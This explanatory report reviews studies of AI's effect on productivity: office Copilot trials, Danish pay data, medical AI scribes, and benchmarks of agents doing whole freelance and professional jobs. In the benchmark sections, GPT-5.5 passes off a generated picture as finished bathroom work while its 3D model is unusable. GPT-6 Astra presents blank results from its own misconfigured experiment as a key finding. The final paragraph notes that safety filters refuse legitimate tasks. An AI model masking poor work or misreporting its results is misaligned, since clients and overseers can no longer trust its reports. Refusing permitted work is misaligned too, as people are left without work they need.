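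Better answers to set problems do not always lead to better business results. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis et al., 2023) studied 640 small-business owners in Kenya. For five months, some could ask a GPT-4-based adviser for help over WhatsApp, while the others had a standard business guide. Imas reports no clear average effect on revenue or profit. Businesses that had been doing well improved by about 15%, while those that had been doing badly got 8% to 10% worse, the opposite of the pattern in the set tasks. This may be because the owners had to decide what to ask and which advice suited their business, whereas in a set task the question is already chosen.

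### What office workers could change by themselves

In an ordinary job, people have to find their own uses for AI among their meetings and emails. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in this setting, run at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. About half of the 7,137 workers received Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds a language model to Microsoft's email, meeting and document programs. It can summarise a chain of emails, draft a reply or list what people agreed in a meeting, and it is a different product from the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Three of the four researchers work for Microsoft, which sells the tool.

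The researchers used records of when people opened emails, joined video meetings and edited documents, but did not see the content. The table gives the average before the trial, the effect of having access to Copilot, and the estimated effect of using it in at least half the weeks.

| Measure | Average before | Effect of access | Effect of regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours a week on email | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
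| Email conversations answered per week | 13.6 | no clear change | no clear change |
| Hours a week in video meetings | 5.2 | no clear change | no clear change |
| Hours from start to finish of a document with several authors | 288 | −42 | −73 |
| Hours from start to finish of a document with one author | 158 | no clear change | no clear change |
| Documents completed per week | 0.76 | no clear change | no clear change |

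Regular users appear to have cut their email time by 31% while answering as many conversations as before. That figure is probably too high, partly because the calculation assumes that only regular users saved time, when occasional users may have saved some too.

The second is how the researchers counted email time. They counted a session as continuing until the person went 15 minutes without opening another email. Someone who opens one email every ten minutes all morning therefore counts as doing email the whole time. If that person deals with the same emails in one half-hour, the recorded time falls by hours even if the work takes just as long. Copilot users did group their email into fewer sessions. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion report on the experiment, gives a saving of only half an hour a week, but it counts only time spent reading. The real saving is probably between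 the two figures.

Fewer interruptions are useful in themselves. Regular users gained about four hours a week of email-free time, in blocks of at least 30 minutes, and did less email outside working hours.

Meetings did not get shorter, although people used Copilot more in the meeting program than anywhere else. Dillon and colleagues consider two explanations. Meetings may have become more useful, so people held more of them or did more in them, cancelling out any time saved. Or workers may have been unable to shorten meetings without their colleagues' agreement. At the time, each firm could buy at most 300 licences, and the typical participant had only one close colleague with the tool.

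Dillon and colleagues favour the second explanation because people mostly changed what they could change alone. They reorganised their inboxes, and those with access joined meetings late or left early slightly more often, but they spent as much time as before in regular meetings. However, the companion report found that meeting time clearly fell in about as many firms as it clearly rose, so an average change of zero may hide real changes in both directions.

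If coordination is the obstacle, workers with more colleagues on Copilot should have changed their habits more. There was no clear sign that they did, but this is a weak test. Even in the half of the sample with the most colleagues on Copilot, only 37% of a worker's close colleagues had access on average, so the trial can't show what happens when a whole department gets the tool and reorganises around it.

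Use also varied widely between firms, from an average of 6% of weeks at one to 75% at another. The firm a person worked for predicted use better than their industry or earlier work habits did. Training and management may explain this, but the study had no data on either.

### Minutes saved in the British civil service

The UK government ran a larger trial of the same tool in late 2024, giving it to 20,000 staff in 12 organisations for three months. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports an average saving of 26 minutes a day, or about 6% of a normal working day. The figure comes from a survey in which 7,115 users chose a range, from under five minutes to more than an hour. The analysts took the middle of each range and counted the top answer as 60 minutes.

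Capping the top answer lowers the average, but the mix of respondents probably raises it. Only 2% of respondents had not used Copilot at all, whereas about 20% of licence holders had not used it in the previous month, so respondents were keener users than most. The survey also had no comparison group, so the 26-minute figure is based entirely on users' own estimates of how long their work would have taken without Copilot.

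The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compares survey responses from 1,716 staff with Copilot and 2,535 without it, adjusting for differences in grade, type of job and enthusiasm for AI. It estimates that users saved an average of 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. But the users had volunteered or been nominated by colleagues, and the department had no data from before the trial.

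The 19 minutes is also hard to interpret. The department reports savings of 26 minutes on searching for information and 25 minutes on writing emails, which add up to 51, so the 19 minutes seems to be an average per task rather than a daily total. Saving 19 minutes on each of eight tasks would add up to about two and a half hours a day, yet only 30% of users said they saved more than one hour. People may be bad at estimating how long they spend on small tasks.

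The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) looked more closely at what the savings were worth. The department gave out 1,000 licences and asked users to keep a diary for a week. The 300 usable diaries recorded about 1,400 tasks, with the time each took and an estimate of how long it would have taken without Copilot. The department then corrected the savings by counting all the time spent on a task as a loss if the user hadn't used Copilot's output or had done the task only because Copilot was available.

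| Task | Hours saved, as reported | Hours saved after corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Transcribing or summarising a meeting | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Brainstorming | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Editing documents | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0 |
| Scheduling | 0 | −0.6 |

The corrections remove more than two thirds of the reported saving on data analysis but only a small part of the saving on drafting. They are probably too large, because they give additional tasks no value. The uncorrected figures are too high, because they include work that nobody needed, like the optional tasks that inflated estimates for METR's staff. The true value should lie between the two columns.

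The department also watched six Copilot users and five colleagues without it do short exercises. Copilot users summarised reports in about 13 minutes instead of 42, and more accurately. They made slides in 11 minutes instead of 19, but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while the others scored 5. In Excel they were both slower and less accurate. With so few people, differences in skill could explain any of these results, but the slide exercise shows why time savings are hard to interpret without also checking quality.

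Legal and policy staff told interviewers that Copilot helped them less than it helped staff in human resources and communications. They used it for simple tasks, but one said that in legal text "it's important that every word is right".

The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity. There may still have been an effect, because productivity was not a key aim of the evaluation and the department collected little data on it. The evaluators interviewed only six colleagues without Copilot, who had noticed no improvement in the output of those who had it. Most users (72%) said they were satisfied with the tool, but this does not show whether they got more done.

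### Pay and working hours in Denmark

If AI made office workers much more productive, their employers might pay them more or need fewer of them. Humlum and Vestergaard looked for such effects by linking a survey to Danish payroll records. In late 2024, about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces described how they used AI chatbots. They worked in 11 occupations that chatbots should affect strongly, including accountants, legal professionals, journalists, office clerks, teachers and software developers.

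Chatbot users reported saving an average of 2.8% of their working hours, or about one hour in a 37-hour week. The average ranged from 6.8% for marketing staff whose employers encouraged chatbot use to 0.6% for teachers whose schools did not. The average for all workers was lower because non-users saved nothing. Humlum and Vestergaard treat the 2.8% as an upper bound, because earlier research on Microsoft's Copilot suggests that people overstate their savings.

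The figure is far below the 37% in Noy and Zhang's experiment mainly because workers used chatbots for so little of their job. The typical user used one only every third or fourth day, and spent 5% to 6% of working time with it on those days. If a tool saves 37% of the time on tasks that fill 7.5% of the week, it saves 2.8% of the week. The experiments also covered occupations where chatbots help most. Accountants and financial advisers in Denmark reported savings about half as large as workers did in the occupations the experiments had studied.

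To measure the effect on pay, Humlum and Vestergaard compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Users whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9% more than non-users, but this gap existed before the release, so it can't be attributed to ChatGPT. After the release, neither pay nor recorded hours changed measurably for users relative to non-users.

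The first version of the study, from May 2025, followed pay until June 2024 and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, extended the records to December 2024. Their results are consistent with no effect and rule out an average increase or decrease of 2% or more, which would be 800 kroner for someone earning 40,000 kroner a month.

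The study would therefore have detected a pay rise that matched the full 2.8% time saving, but it could easily have missed a smaller one. In the 2025 version, an estimated 3% to 7% of workers' productivity gains reached their pay, so a 2.8% gain would raise pay by at most 0.2%. Estimates for single occupations are much less precise, and in the first version they generally ruled out only changes above 6%.

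The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day and for those who reported saving more than an hour a day. Total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbots changed by no more than 2% relative to other workplaces. Jobs for young workers declined in several of the 11 occupations, but not noticeably more at workplaces that encouraged AI.

A comparison of users with non-users would miss any change that affected both groups equally. Any such change seems unlikely to have been large, since 99.5% of non-users said chatbots had not affected their earnings. A bigger limitation is that the comparison measures pay and hours rather than output. A salaried lawyer who drafts contracts faster and takes on a few more may earn the same for years. Humlum and Vestergaard had data on firms' revenue only up to 2022, so they could not check whether workplaces that used AI produced more. Their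 findings are strong evidence against large early effects on pay and jobs, but they do not rule out a gain of a few percent in output.

The one clear change in the payroll records was that chatbot users moved into new occupations more often. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers. But people often change occupation to earn more, and this comparison is with workers in general, not with people who moved without using AI. Chatbots may have helped some chatbot users learn a new job, but the pay difference doesn't measure that help.

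The Copilot trials and the Danish study cover 2023 to early 2025, when office staff mostly used AI to answer questions, draft text and summarise. They provide little evidence about agents that work through long assignments alone, which researchers have since tested on tasks from banking, law and consulting. A more capable tool could help with much more of the working week than the Danish chatbots did, though it would not by itself shorten meetings that colleagues still want to hold.

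### Where the saved time goes

Most people say they spend the time they save on other work. In the 2026 version of the Danish study, 85% of chatbot users said they spent it on other tasks, about 30% said they spent more time on the task that had become faster, and fewer than 10% said they took extra breaks or leisure (they could give more than one answer). At the Department for Work and Pensions, 89% of users who had saved time said they used it for other work, and about 60% said they improved the quality of their work or planned ahead. Staff may be reluctant to tell their employer that they rested, but the Danish study found a similar pattern when it surveyed workers through the national statistics office.

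Whether output rises depends on how workers use the time they save. Some civil servants said they moved from note-taking to projects they wouldn't otherwise have had time for, which their employer would presumably value. Others went to training sessions or took a walk at lunchtime.

Checking AI output uses up some of the time it saves. In the Department for Business and Trade's diaries, users spent less time than usual checking about half of the emails they wrote with Copilot, but more time than usual checking 30% of the presentations. One user at the Department for Work and Pensions said they had to check Copilot's results so carefully that doing the job by hand "would have been better".

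AI also creates new tasks. About 8% of Danish chatbot users reported such tasks when their employer did nothing to promote AI, compared with about 17% when their employer encouraged use, provided a chatbot or offered training. Roughly two fifths of the new tasks involved producing something with AI, such as marketing copy. About a third involved reviewing its output or dealing with rules and ethics, and about a quarter involved fitting AI into the workplace, such as writing a policy on its use.

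Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that this reorganisation helps explain why pay and hours have not changed, and that larger gains may follow once firms have adapted. That is plausible for setting up tools and writing policies, which a firm mostly does once, but less plausible for checking output, which continues as long as the output needs checking.

Some of the new work falls on people who don't use AI. About 10% of Danish teachers who had never used a chatbot said that AI had added to their workload, mostly because they now had to watch for and respond to pupils' use of it. When pupils save time by having a chatbot write their essays, for example, teachers have to spend time working out who wrote them.

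## Clinical notes in medicine

Doctors do a lot of office work, but their output also includes patient visits, which researchers can count. US doctors spend about 2.3 hours on documentation for every eight hours of patient care, according to *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026). An *AI scribe* listens to the consultation and drafts the medical note. The share of US clinicians using AI for notes or billing codes rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026, according to a survey cited in *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), a briefing from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

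The doctor starts a recording, often with a phone app, and talks to the patient as usual. Software turns the speech into text, and a language model summarizes it in a draft note. The doctor then checks, corrects and signs the draft. According to *Policy brief* (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025), some AI scribes put the draft straight into the hospital's electronic record, while others leave the doctor to transfer it. After the visit, billing staff or another program translates the note into standard codes for the insurer.

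### What the randomised trials found

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a two-month trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) that randomly assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival called Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports a Wisconsin trial of a third product, Abridge. In that trial, 66 clinicians received Abridge in three waves, in random order, and the researchers compared those who had it with those still waiting.

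In *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026), 160 clinicians at Duke University tried two unnamed products one after the other. Half started with each product, and no group went without a scribe.

| Product | Compared with | Time spent on notes | Burnout or exhaustion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nabla (UCLA) | Usual practice | 9.5% less | 0.23 points lower on a 0–4 scale, possibly chance |
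| DAX Copilot (UCLA) | Usual practice | 1.7% less, possibly chance | 0.32 points lower on a 0–4 scale |
| Abridge (Wisconsin) | Clinicians still waiting | About 20 minutes a day less | 0.44 points lower on a 1–5 scale |
| Product B (Duke) | Product A | 3.2 minutes a day less | No meaningful difference |

The UCLA estimates for Nabla and DAX Copilot are imprecise and their ranges overlap, so they don't show that Nabla is better. They also measure the effect of having access to the tools rather than of using them. Doctors used Nabla in only 30% of visits and DAX Copilot in 34%, whereas the Wisconsin clinicians typically used Abridge for 71% of their notes. They had volunteered, so they were probably keener than average to use it.

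The trials provide little evidence that scribes reduce after-hours work. In Wisconsin, the reduction shrank to about 11 minutes a day once the researchers excluded the most extreme 3% of observations, and the remaining reduction could be due to chance. Chowdhury and colleagues also found after-hours work largely unaffected. *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health* (Bruce, 2026) reports that after-hours work fell by up to 16.6% at one US health system, but an "up to" figure is the best result, not the average.

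Scribes also make mistakes. UCLA's doctors said they "occasionally" found clinically significant inaccuracies, with average scores of 2.7 for DAX Copilot and 2.8 for Nabla on a five-point scale. The trial recorded one mild adverse event. In Wisconsin, a language model graded 7,966 notes and gave them an average of 4.44 for accuracy and 3.97 for how well they drew information together. But one model may miss the errors another makes. GAO found few independent studies of accuracy. Some products don't keep the recording, so nobody can check the note against it.

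Doctors' impressions are a poor guide to the time saved, as programmers' were in METR's trial. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a study of 252 doctors, of whom 86.5% thought they were spending less time on documentation. Those who thought so had not saved measurably more time than the others. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, most doctors reported saving hours a week outside clinic, but the record system showed frequent users saving 13.6 minutes a day on notes.

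### Did doctors see more patients?

The largest study of patient numbers, by Rotenstein and colleagues, was not randomised. It covered 8,581 clinicians at five US academic centres, 1,809 of whom received a scribe, mostly by choice. Compared with the others, clinicians with a scribe spent 16 minutes less on documentation per eight scheduled hours, a fall of 10%. Their total time in the record system fell by only 13 minutes, perhaps because they spent some of the saved time checking notes or answering patients' messages. They saw 0.49 more patients a week, an increase of 1.7%. Visits fell in both groups over the study, but by less among those with a scribe.

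Cutting documentation time by 10% means documenting about 11% faster, so the percentage increase in visits was around 15% of the increase in documentation speed. Most of the shortfall arises because documentation is only part of the working day. Before they got a scribe, these clinicians spent 2.7 hours on documentation for every eight scheduled hours, and another 3.5 hours in the record system outside those hours. If the working day is about 11.5 hours, the 16 minutes saved is 2.3% of it. Had clinicians spent every saved minute on patients, they could have seen about 2.4% more.

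It isn't clear that the saved time caused the extra visits, though. Of the three specialty groups, primary care clinicians saved the most time (27 minutes) but had no clear increase in visits. Clinicians in medical specialties saved less than half as much time but added 0.67 visits a week. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants added almost two visits a week, while senior doctors showed no clear increase. Some clinicians may have asked for a scribe because they were already planning to see more patients.

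Evidence on waiting times is even weaker. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, 263 clinicians at six health systems reported better access for urgent patients after 30 days of using an AI scribe. The study had no control group and relied on clinicians' impressions rather than appointment records.

Hospitals can save money when an AI scribe replaces a human one. At Wisconsin's health system, the number of clinicians using remote human scribes fell from 250 to 35, and the cost fell by $4.4 million. But some of the human scribe's work may pass to the doctor. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a pilot in one emergency department where doctors spent 4.3 minutes on each adult patient's note with an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human one.

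### More care or higher bills

US insurers often pay for a visit according to its level of complexity, which the note has to justify. Suppose a patient comes in with a cough and the doctor also adjusts the treatment for their diabetes and high blood pressure. A hurried doctor might write only about the cough and bill for a simple visit. If a scribe records the whole conversation, the fuller note supports a higher charge for the same care.

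Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026) tried to measure both effects at the University of California, San Francisco, in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*. They counted *relative value units*, which Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, uses to set payments. Doctors with an AI scribe billed 1.81 more units a week than they otherwise would have, worth about $3,044 a year at Medicare rates. They also saw 0.80 more patients a week and billed 0.04 more units per visit.

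For a doctor with 20 visits a week, an extra 0.04 units per visit adds 0.8 units a week. On that rough estimate, higher charges per visit account for a little under half of the total gain in billing, and additional visits account for the rest. The San Francisco centre was also one of the five in Rotenstein and colleagues' study, so the two findings aren't independent.

Charges may rise because notes become more accurate. Dai and colleagues point out that busy doctors often leave out long-standing conditions, which a fuller note may include. Charges could also rise because of *upcoding*, which means billing for more than the patient's condition or the doctor's work justifies. Holmgren and colleagues couldn't distinguish the two. Insurers rejected no more claims than before, which could mean that the notes were accurate or that insurers had not yet reacted.

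Some reported increases are much larger. The Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) cites a health system that gained $1,004 per clinician a month, six times the $167 that Rotenstein and colleagues estimated. The larger figure comes from a report on customers of Suki, a company that sells scribes, so it probably shows a favourable case.

Insurers have started to push back. In October 2025, Cigna began paying many claims for the two most complex levels of visit at one level lower unless the note clearly supported the charge. Several insurers have since paused or withdrawn such policies after doctors and state regulators objected. If insurers instead cut rates for everyone, clinics without a scribe will lose income despite never having gained any from one. DHInsights' *Ambient AI scribes are boosting provider revenue* (2026) reports that the consultancy PwC expects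 the cost of treating the same patient under employer plans to rise by 9% in 2027, and names AI billing tools as the fastest-rising cause. In April 2026, however, Axios reported that good data on billing in 2025 did not yet exist.

The higher charge, legitimate or not, is not a productivity gain. If a clinic treats the same patients in the same way and collects 5% more, its revenue per hour rises by 5% but its output of care stays the same. The fuller note could still improve later care, for example if the next doctor learns from it about a forgotten condition, but the billing studies did not measure patients' health.

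### Why the time does not turn into visits

Clinics book patients in fixed slots, while AI scribes save a little time on each note. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* also describes a study of 332 doctors using Abridge, in which each note took 57 seconds less. Over 20 patients, that saves 19 minutes, enough for another short appointment. But the clinic can offer that appointment only if it shortens the others or if the doctor used to finish the notes during clinic hours. An extra patient also needs a free room and somebody to check them in.

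Clinicians put some of the time they save back into talking with patients. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan and Heng, 2026), observers timed 169 consultations by nine clinicians in Singapore. With a scribe, clinicians spent 4.5 minutes on documentation instead of 5.3, and made eye contact with the patient for 77% of the consultation instead of 70%. Total time per patient was 13.2 minutes instead of 13.7, but the study was too small to tell whether that difference was a real saving or chance.

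Legal responsibility sets a firmer limit on productivity gains. A doctor who signs a note is legally responsible for its contents, no matter who or what drafted it. If a patient says they take 15 milligrams of a drug and the scribe writes 50, the doctor has to catch the error, because the next doctor may prescribe from that note. Checking a note before signing it serves the same purpose as code review, but a doctor can't run a note to see whether it works. They have to compare it with their memory of the conversation, which gets harder if they leave the notes until evening.

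Better drafting therefore can't eliminate the time doctors spend on notes as long as they have to read them. It may even add to the reading, since *Ambient Listening in Clinical Practice* (2025) found that doctors spent less time writing but had longer notes to review. Hospitals could let the software file notes without review, but Dai and colleagues recommend that they switch off automatic acceptance and make doctors actively check diagnoses and billing items. More accurate software would make skipping the review more tempting, but somebody would still have to accept liability for the remaining errors, and a wrong dose can do great harm even if such errors are rare.

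Payment rules also influence what clinics do with a scribe. A clinic paid by the visit can earn more by seeing more patients. It can also do so by documenting the same visits more fully, which needs no extra rooms or staff. Private Medicare Advantage plans receive a fixed amount per member, adjusted for diagnoses, so they gain from longer lists of diagnoses even if members don't see a doctor more often. None of the five centres in Rotenstein and colleagues' study required clinicians to see more patients in return for a scribe.

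### Benefits that productivity figures miss

Many hospitals bought scribes to relieve exhausted doctors, so counting visits may be the wrong test. In Wisconsin, the share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56% to 35%. UCLA's doctors reported a lower workload with both products, although the result for Nabla could be due to chance. In Singapore, 27 of the 39 patients surveyed said the doctor had focused on them more. Calmer doctors who look at their patients provide better care, but a count of visits doesn't capture that improvement. The main US productivity measure wouldn't capture it either, partly because it excludes non-profit institutions, which run many hospitals.

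The evidence for these benefits is better than the evidence for extra visits, but doctors knew whether they had a scribe and rated their own exhaustion, so some of the improvement may reflect enthusiasm for a new tool. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a review that pooled the available studies, found that the likely range of effects on burnout in a new setting includes no benefit.

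Lower burnout could also eventually increase the number of visits if fewer doctors quit. Clinicians in Rotenstein and colleagues' study saw about 28 patients a week before they got a scribe. If scribes kept one clinician in 58 from leaving, that would preserve as many visits as the measured gain of 0.49 visits per clinician per week. In Wisconsin, nearly all of the ten clinicians interviewed after the trial said they would be disappointed or would consider leaving if they lost the scribe. The 24-week trial was too short to show whether they would actually leave.

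## Whole jobs given to AI agents

An AI scribe or a chatbot speeds up only part of a job, so the rest of the job limits the gain. An autonomous agent that did the whole job would mostly avoid this limit. People would still have to write the assignment and check the result, but an hour of their time might replace a week of somebody else's work. Researchers have begun to test how often agents can do whole jobs outside software development.

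### The Remote Labor Index

The best-known test, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), uses 240 completed freelance projects, collected mostly from people who work through Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. Each project includes the written brief, any files the freelancer needed, and the freelancer's finished work. The projects range from product design, architecture and video to audio editing and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some large ones raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

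An agent receives the same brief and files as the freelancer. Three people then compare the results and decide by majority whether the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried scoring the work against checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

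Any two judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because almost all the work failed. Two judges who each passed 3% of the work at random would also agree 94% of the time. The researchers rechecked all the work that passed, so they probably didn't overstate the early scores by much. As agents improve, more of their work will be borderline, and Mazeika and colleagues expect the judges to disagree more often. Judges spent an average of only 11 minutes on each comparison, so they could easily miss a wrong formula deep in a spreadsheet that a client might notice after a month of use.

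In October 2025, Manus, the best of six agents, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or 6 of 240 projects. Those projects were mostly small and were worth $1,720 in total, or 1.2% of the value of all 240.

Many of the failures were basic. In a review of about 400 evaluations, 45.6% of the agents' work was of poor quality, 35.7% was incomplete, 17.6% had corrupt or unusable files, and 14.8% was inconsistent (some work had several faults). Agents delivered 8-second videos when the client asked for 8 minutes, and drew houses that looked different from one view to the next. They did better at separating vocals from a recording, making sound effects for a retro video game, designing logos and adverts, writing reports, and programming interactive charts.

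The index leaves out some common kinds of remote work. It excludes tutoring and project management because they require dealing with clients or colleagues, and search-engine marketing because the results take too long to appear. It also excludes back-end programming, which means writing the software that runs on a server, because judges can't easily assess it in a web browser. Agents would probably do worse on tutoring and project management than on the average project, and better on back-end programming, so a complete sample could raise or lower their scores.

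### From 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months

The best score has risen quickly. The July 2026 figure comes from *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* by the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit that developed the index with the data company Scale AI. The November figure comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
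|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Before July 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

With 240 projects, chance could move the latest figure by about six points in either direction, far too little to explain the rise. Other leading models are well behind, with Anthropic's own Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both at about 21% in Anthropic's table.

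Better harnesses explain part of the improvement. For the July tests, the Center ran the models in Claude Code and Codex, let them operate programs by viewing the screen and clicking, and installed more than 30 professional applications for design, video, sound and office work. Each agent had up to 24 hours per project. A second agent, acting as a demanding client, opened the files and checked them against the brief. The first agent revised its work until the second accepted it or the money ran out. The results show that a coding agent with a few additions can do some complete jobs in other trades. This is the most direct evidence so far that the tools themselves carry over.

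The July results also show how much could still go wrong. The Center published three examples of Fable 5's work, and says a client would have accepted none of them:

- A jeweller's client wanted a 3D model of an existing engagement ring with a differently shaped stone. Fable 5's version looked good at first, but the prongs holding the stone were crude.
- A tree-care company wanted a one-minute animated advert to go with a recorded voice. The newer models' animations were smoother and better synchronised than earlier ones, but still not professional.
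- A homeowner wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. Fable 5 drew the most accurate plan of the three models, but it too fell short of the professional's.

GPT-5.5's attempt at the bathroom was more troubling. It submitted an attractive picture that it had made with an image generator, but its 3D model was a misshapen block with no surface detail. A client who looked only at the picture would not have discovered the problem until someone tried to use the model.

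An agent that completes 41.3% of projects cuts a client's costs by less than 41.3%, because the client also has to pay for running the agent and checking its work. Suppose a client tries the agent first on every $200 project and hires a freelancer whenever it fails. The client spends an average of $83 less per project on freelancers, so trying the agent saves money only if running it and checking its work cost less than that. In July, the Center allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each project, which is more than $83. On a $633 project, the average saving on freelancers would be $261. Mazeika and colleagues' measure of cost savings, *autoflation*, counts the AI's cost only on projects it completed, so it leaves out the failed attempts that a real client would also pay for.

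### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Freelance projects come with a complete brief, whereas employees have to find out much of what they need to know. In February 2026, a researcher at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave agents three real tasks from its staff's work, and the agents failed all three (Epoch AI, *How close is AI to taking my job*).

A larger test followed in October, with 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of new research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each of six models got its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task with no human help.

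In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), staff scored the models' results against a *rubric*, a list of the requirements they would expect a colleague to meet. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest score, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work that required judgement.

Epoch would have rejected or sent back the agent's work on every one of these tasks if an employee had submitted it. A score of 65% also doesn't mean the agent saved 65% of the time, because the requirements it met may have been the easier ones. If a report has tidy charts and clear prose but answers the wrong question, the person who takes over may have to start again.

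One task required the agent to run a pilot experiment, a small trial that shows whether a larger one is worth doing. GPT-6 Astra had to test other AI models, and it mistakenly set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that language models read and write, and the experimenter can limit how many a model may use. Many current models work through a problem at length before answering, so if the limit is too low, they run out of tokens before they reach an answer.

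Suppose a model answers 80% of the questions correctly when it has enough room to finish. If 22% of its runs stop early and count as wrong, and these include easy and hard questions alike, its score falls to about 62%. A weaker model that reasons more briefly might then score higher. A careful researcher would notice the blank answers, raise the limit and rerun the experiment.

GPT-6 Astra noticed the blank answers but presented them as a key finding about what the models could do. That is worse than missing them, because someone who reads only the report gets a confident explanation instead of a warning. Ordinary software tests might not have caught the problem, since a program can run without errors while measuring the wrong thing.

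Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch removed chart-making from the test and now partly automates it in its daily work. The 65% average therefore leaves out a task that agents do well.

Newer models have not changed the overall result. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the test in November with those two models and four others, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. The test is a small set of tasks from one unusual workplace, so it can't show how agents would do at a bank or a council office. But unlike the Remote Labor Index, it tests whether an agent can work out what its employer wants from the material a new colleague would receive.

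### Why scores differ so much

Two other tests of professional work have produced very different results. APEX-Agents covers investment banking, corporate law and management consulting. The agents work in Google's office programs on tasks that take a professional several hours. In late September 2026, Sonnet 5.5 led the leaderboard in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* with 75.5%, give or take 4.7 points. Mercor hires professionals to help train and test AI.

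The GDPx benchmark, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, finance, biology and chip design. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report in *GDPx* that the best model, Opus 5.5, scored 12% when the benchmark launched at the start of November. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra had raised the record to 19.3% and Fable 5.2 had scored 16.4%.

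| Test | Kind of work | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | Banking, law and consulting tasks in office programs | 75.5% (September 2026) |
| Epoch AI | 11 tasks done by its own staff | 65% of requirements met, no model up to standard (October 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Complete freelance projects | 41.3% (November 2026) |
| GDPx | Very hard specialist tasks | 19.3% (November 2026) |

Most of the difference between scores on APEX-Agents and GDPx probably comes from the choice of tasks. GDPx was designed so that current models would mostly fail and it could still distinguish between future ones. Its tasks were written with 14 specialist companies. It covers fields in which customers would pay for the most capable models, and deliberately leaves out government, insurance and real estate. A score of 12% or 19% on GDPx therefore doesn't show how often agents fail at ordinary office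 work. In law and finance, nearly every model scored zero on GDPx at launch, while agents completed most of the banking and legal tasks in APEX-Agents. Both results can be right if APEX-Agents contains routine work and GDPx contains the hardest cases.

For the same reason, ranking professions by their scores on different tests makes little sense. The best score on Mercor's software engineering test was 67.6%, lower than the best score on its test of banking, law and consulting. Mercor may have written harder programming tasks, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that agents are better at law than at programming.

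The grading rules can matter just as much. Some tests give partial credit for each requirement an agent meets, while others count a task only if the agent meets them all. If a task has ten requirements and an agent has a 90% chance of meeting each, independently of the others, it will average 90% with partial credit but meet all ten only 35% of the time (0.9^10). At 65% per requirement, it would meet all ten in about 1% of tasks. Epoch's headline figure uses partial credit. The leading agents would have scored zero if Epoch had marked the same work only as acceptable or not.

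GDPx normally marks its legal and financial tasks as all or nothing, which helps explain the zeros. Kan and colleagues also publish partial-credit scores because the strict scores barely show which model is closer to succeeding. An employer needs both, because partial credit suggests how useful a draft might be to a person who finishes the job, but the strict score is the better guide to whether that person is still needed.

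Refusals also lower some scores on GDPx. The strongest models have filters for dangerous requests, which sometimes block legitimate tasks in cybersecurity, biology and AI safety research. For a biologist who needs the work done, a refusal is as useless as a wrong answer, but it doesn't show that the model was unable to do the task.

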